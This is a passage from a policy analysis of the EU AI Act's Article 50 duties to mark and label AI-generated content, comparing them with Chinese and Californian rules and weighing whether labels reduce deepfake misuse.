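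Deliberate removal is the hardest test for a watermark. In a 2024 competition held with NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, teams tried to strip invisible watermarks from images. The winners, Shamshad and colleagues, reported removing 95.7% of the watermarks with negligible loss of image quality. The result does not show how well commercial watermarks would have resisted removal. The entrants were specialists, but once specialists publish a method, others can package it as an app.

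*Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used AI image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% and visible deepfake labels in 18%. The study predates the Article 50 duty, so it does not show that the other systems broke the law. It is a useful baseline for judging whether Article 50 changes anything, and researchers could easily repeat it now because testing requires only an ordinary account.

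### What deployers must disclose

The agency that made the bakery video cannot rely on the provider's mark for disclosure, because viewers must be able to see or hear the disclosure without any tool, no later than when they first encounter the content. A bakery chain that commissioned the advertisement without deciding whether and how the agency used AI does not have this duty, and neither does a website that only hosts the video.

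Only images, sound and video can be deepfakes under the Act, and they must resemble "existing" people, animals, things, places or events. The European Commission interprets "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist, so an invented but realistic politician counts, while a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. Content can be a deepfake even if nobody intends to deceive. The likely audience also matters, so a video that would fool only children may count if children are likely to see it.

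This broad reading helps against invented witnesses and fake disasters, but it stretches the word "existing" a long way. The guidelines are not binding, and a company fined over a video of a nonexistent person would have a reasonable argument before the Court of Justice.

A lighter disclosure rule applies to art and satire. The makers of a film with a digitally de-aged actor must still disclose the de-aging, but they can do so in a way that does not spoil the film. The lighter rule applies only if the work's artistic, satirical or fictional nature is evident to the audience. If a video is both creative and informative, the ordinary rule applies.

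Deployers must also disclose AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as a newspaper's AI summary of a council decision. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission expects at least a fact-check, so correcting spelling alone is not enough. The exemption no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after the review.

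That exemption probably covers most reputable newspapers, but a careless publisher can falsely claim to have done a review. Officials would need drafts or editing records to disprove the claim. They only need to watch a deepfake video and find out how it was made.

### Dates in force and the marking code

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The grace period for older systems, which the European Union added as Article 111(4), covered only machine-readable marking and ended on 2 December. Between those dates, an agency using an older video generator could lawfully receive an unmarked file but still had to label the deepfake it published. Nobody has to mark content generated before August, but public-interest text written before then and published since does need a label.

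National authorities enforce most of these duties. The Chinese news report *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes the Polish office that opened on 28 October as the first national AI enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up. It also corrects earlier Chinese coverage that gave the maximum fine for unmarked content as 7% of turnover. The maximum for transparency breaches is 3%, and the 7% maximum applies to breaches of the ban on systems that make sexual abuse imagery.

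The Commission published the final Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content on 10 June 2026. It found the code adequate on 8 July and the AI Board agreed the next day, according to Morais Leitão (2026). Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show that its own methods comply, for instance by comparing them with the code's measures.

IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, sets out the main commitments for providers. Providers will use both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, so that one can survive if the other fails. As far as feasible, they will not intentionally strip existing marks from files that users upload. They will forbid users to strip marks from the system's output, and will let the public check content free of charge. Fingerprinting and logging, in which a provider compares a file with a record of its past outputs, are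 optional. Deployers commit to using standard icons that the EU provides.

A fact-checker with a suspicious image may now have to try each company's detector in turn. The code's signatories have until 2 February 2027 to fix this, either by routing queries through a common standard or by adding a public signpost that shows which detector to use. IPTC states that no technical solution yet meets all four legal criteria, so the code is partly a plan for meeting them.

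By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission (2026). The providers' section had 103 signatories and the deployers' section 219, so 56 organisations had signed both. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also Lufthansa, Bulgari and the National Bank of Romania. Meta signed too, although it had refused to sign the code for general-purpose models. xAI, whose chatbot Grok produced the sexual images described earlier, was not on the list.

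### China and California

China and California chose different people to carry the burden:

| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 2 August 2026; marking by older systems since 2 December 2026 | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026, postponed from 1 January |
| Content covered | Audio, images, video and text | Audio, images, video, text and virtual scenes | Audio, images and video |
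| Which AI services | Generative systems of any size | Generative services offered to the public | Systems with more than 1 million monthly users |
| Duties for online platforms | None under Article 50 | Check for marks and label posts | Show provenance data from 1 January 2027 |

China's labelling measures, issued by the Cyberspace Administration and three other bodies, require hidden metadata and, for content likely to confuse the public, a visible label. Platforms tell viewers whether a post is confirmed, possible or suspected AI content. Users must declare AI content they post, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. A user can request a file without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months, which helps the authorities find the user. The EU's approach protects privacy better, because the European Commission does not want marking and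 detection to process information about who created the content.

California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to embed a hidden disclosure in AI-generated media, offer users a visible one and supply a free detection tool. A violation can cost $5,000 a day. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must let people attach provenance data to the pictures they take.

The platform duties in China and California address a weakness in Article 50. Even if a provider marks every video correctly, viewers won't benefit if the platform ignores or deletes the marks. The Digital Services Act partly fills this gap by listing prominent markings among the measures that very large platforms may take against systemic risks.

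### The two kinds of rule compared

| | Capability rules (Article 55) | Transparency duties (Article 50(2) and (4)) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model among the most capable, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP | A system that generates or substantially alters content; the use of AI for a deepfake or a public-interest text |
| Who is bound | A small number of model providers | Providers of generative systems and organisations that use them |
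| What officials assess | How much the model would help someone cause large-scale harm, and how well safeguards reduce the risk | Whether software can detect the mark and people can see the label |
| When | Before release and throughout the model's life | From the system's launch, for every covered output, and at each person's first exposure |
| Evidence required | Capability tests, scenarios, safeguard tests and estimates of harm | Detection rates, false-alarm rates, tests after editing, and the published content |
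| Remedy | Better safeguards, restricted access or withdrawal | A working mark and detector, or a visible label |
| What failure looks like | A criminal takes over a network with help that the provider underestimated | A viewer takes a fake for a real recording, or a detector flags a real one |

It is usually easier to prove that a provider breached a transparency duty than that it underestimated a dangerous capability. Officials can download a video, run a detector and look for a label. To prove that a provider underestimated its model's hacking ability, they may need the model's weights, a cyber range and several weeks, and they still have to argue about how much risk is acceptable. But enforcing transparency duties may also achieve less, since a system can pass every marking test and still be dangerous.

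### Four cases that test the distinction

The European Commission states that officials and platforms should ignore an "AI-generated" label when deciding whether content is illegal, so adding one to a sexual deepfake of a colleague does not make it lawful. The mark that the AI provider adds may still help investigators, because signed metadata can identify the system that made the image. If many such images come from one product, that is evidence that its safeguards are inadequate under the ban on systems that make such material. The mark can help officials act against the product, but this protects the victim only indirectly.

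Labelling exploit code as AI-written does not make it safer, because the program will break into the same computers with or without the label. The European Commission excludes source code from the marking duty, and this exclusion can cover comments that form part of the code. A written report that explains the exploit to a client would normally need a mark, although it is less dangerous than the program. This difference makes sense only because Article 50 is about deception. Marks in code could help investigators attribute an attack, just as over-explanatory comments helped Google infer that AI had written an exploit, but an attacker could delete the marks in seconds.

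Cloned voices are harder to classify. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. Suppose a criminal in the EU telephones an accountant in the cloned voice of her finance director. Several rules apply at once:

- Fraud law punishes the caller, whatever technology produced the voice.
- The provider of the voice tool must mark the audio.
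- The caller may have to label it. Under the European Commission's test of regular income, a habitual fraudster is a deployer, whereas someone who does it once may be exempt.
- If an AI agent conducts the conversation itself, its provider must design it to disclose that it is an AI.
- Data-protection law and rights over a person's voice protect the finance director.

Most of these rules would not protect the accountant. A fraudster will not disclose that the voice is fake, and she cannot run a detector during a phone call. The voice company could help much more by verifying that the finance director agreed to the cloning, but Article 50 does not require this. The transparency duty may help to reconstruct the crime afterwards, if somebody recorded the call and the mark survived the phone line.

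Election deepfakes come closest to joining the two kinds of rule. Suppose the bakery video instead showed the politician announcing her withdrawal on the eve of an election. A rival party that published the video would have to label it, but a private supporter would not. Satire would need only the lighter disclosure. The provider of the video generator would have to mark the file in every case.

If the provider of the underlying model has signed the Safety and Security chapter, it must also assess the risk of "harmful manipulation", which the chapter defines as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A single fake video, labelled or not, would probably not reach that scale, but a model that could hold a million persuasive, personalised conversations with voters might, even if it never produced a deepfake and told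 everyone that it was an AI. Watermark tests don't measure persuasion, so the provider would have to measure it separately, for example by comparing changes of opinion between people who talk to the model and people who don't.

### Do labels reduce misuse?

One argument for labels is that much misuse takes little effort. Many people who spread a fake use a popular app, keep its default settings and never think about the metadata. Removing the mark takes time, and some people who would readily forward a fake will not bother to do it. If the mark survives, a platform can warn viewers automatically. A label can also prevent unintended harm, as when a joke reaches people who don't know it is one.

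Critics reply that the people who do the most damage will strip the marks or use an open-weight model that never added any. Article 50 has little effect on these people. It doesn't require private individuals to label what they make, or developers who release only a model to mark its output, and anonymous operators will ignore both duties. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, an audio clip circulated in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Whoever made it wanted listeners to think it was real, and would have been very unlikely to comply with a labelling law.

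Labels could even help such people. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found in *The Implied Truth Effect* that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without them. The experiment concerned fact-checkers' warnings, so the effect of AI labels may differ. But people used to seeing labels on synthetic videos could easily take a missing label as a sign of authenticity. A politician filmed taking a bribe could also run the genuine recording through an AI editor that adds a mark, then cite the mark as proof of forgery.

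Labels on synthetic media are still worth requiring, even though critics are right that they won't stop determined attackers. A label warns a viewer only if the system marks the file, the mark survives, the platform reads it, and the viewer notices the label. If each step works 80% of the time, viewers get the warning for 41% of synthetic videos. If only 38% of systems add a mark, as in the study of image generators, and the other rates stay the same, the figure falls to 19%. Enforcing the marking duty could therefore roughly double the number of warnings viewers get.

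Marking authentic content is more promising against determined attackers than marking fakes. A fraudster can delete a mark from a fake but cannot easily give it the valid signature of a camera or a news agency. If signatures were common, a broadcaster could prove that its recording of a candidate was genuine, and viewers would have reason to doubt an unsigned clip released the night before a vote. This will take years, because most cameras and phones in use do not sign their pictures. Until then, many genuine recordings will also be unsigned, including those of witnesses who need to stay anonymous, so a missing signature should not count as evidence of forgery.
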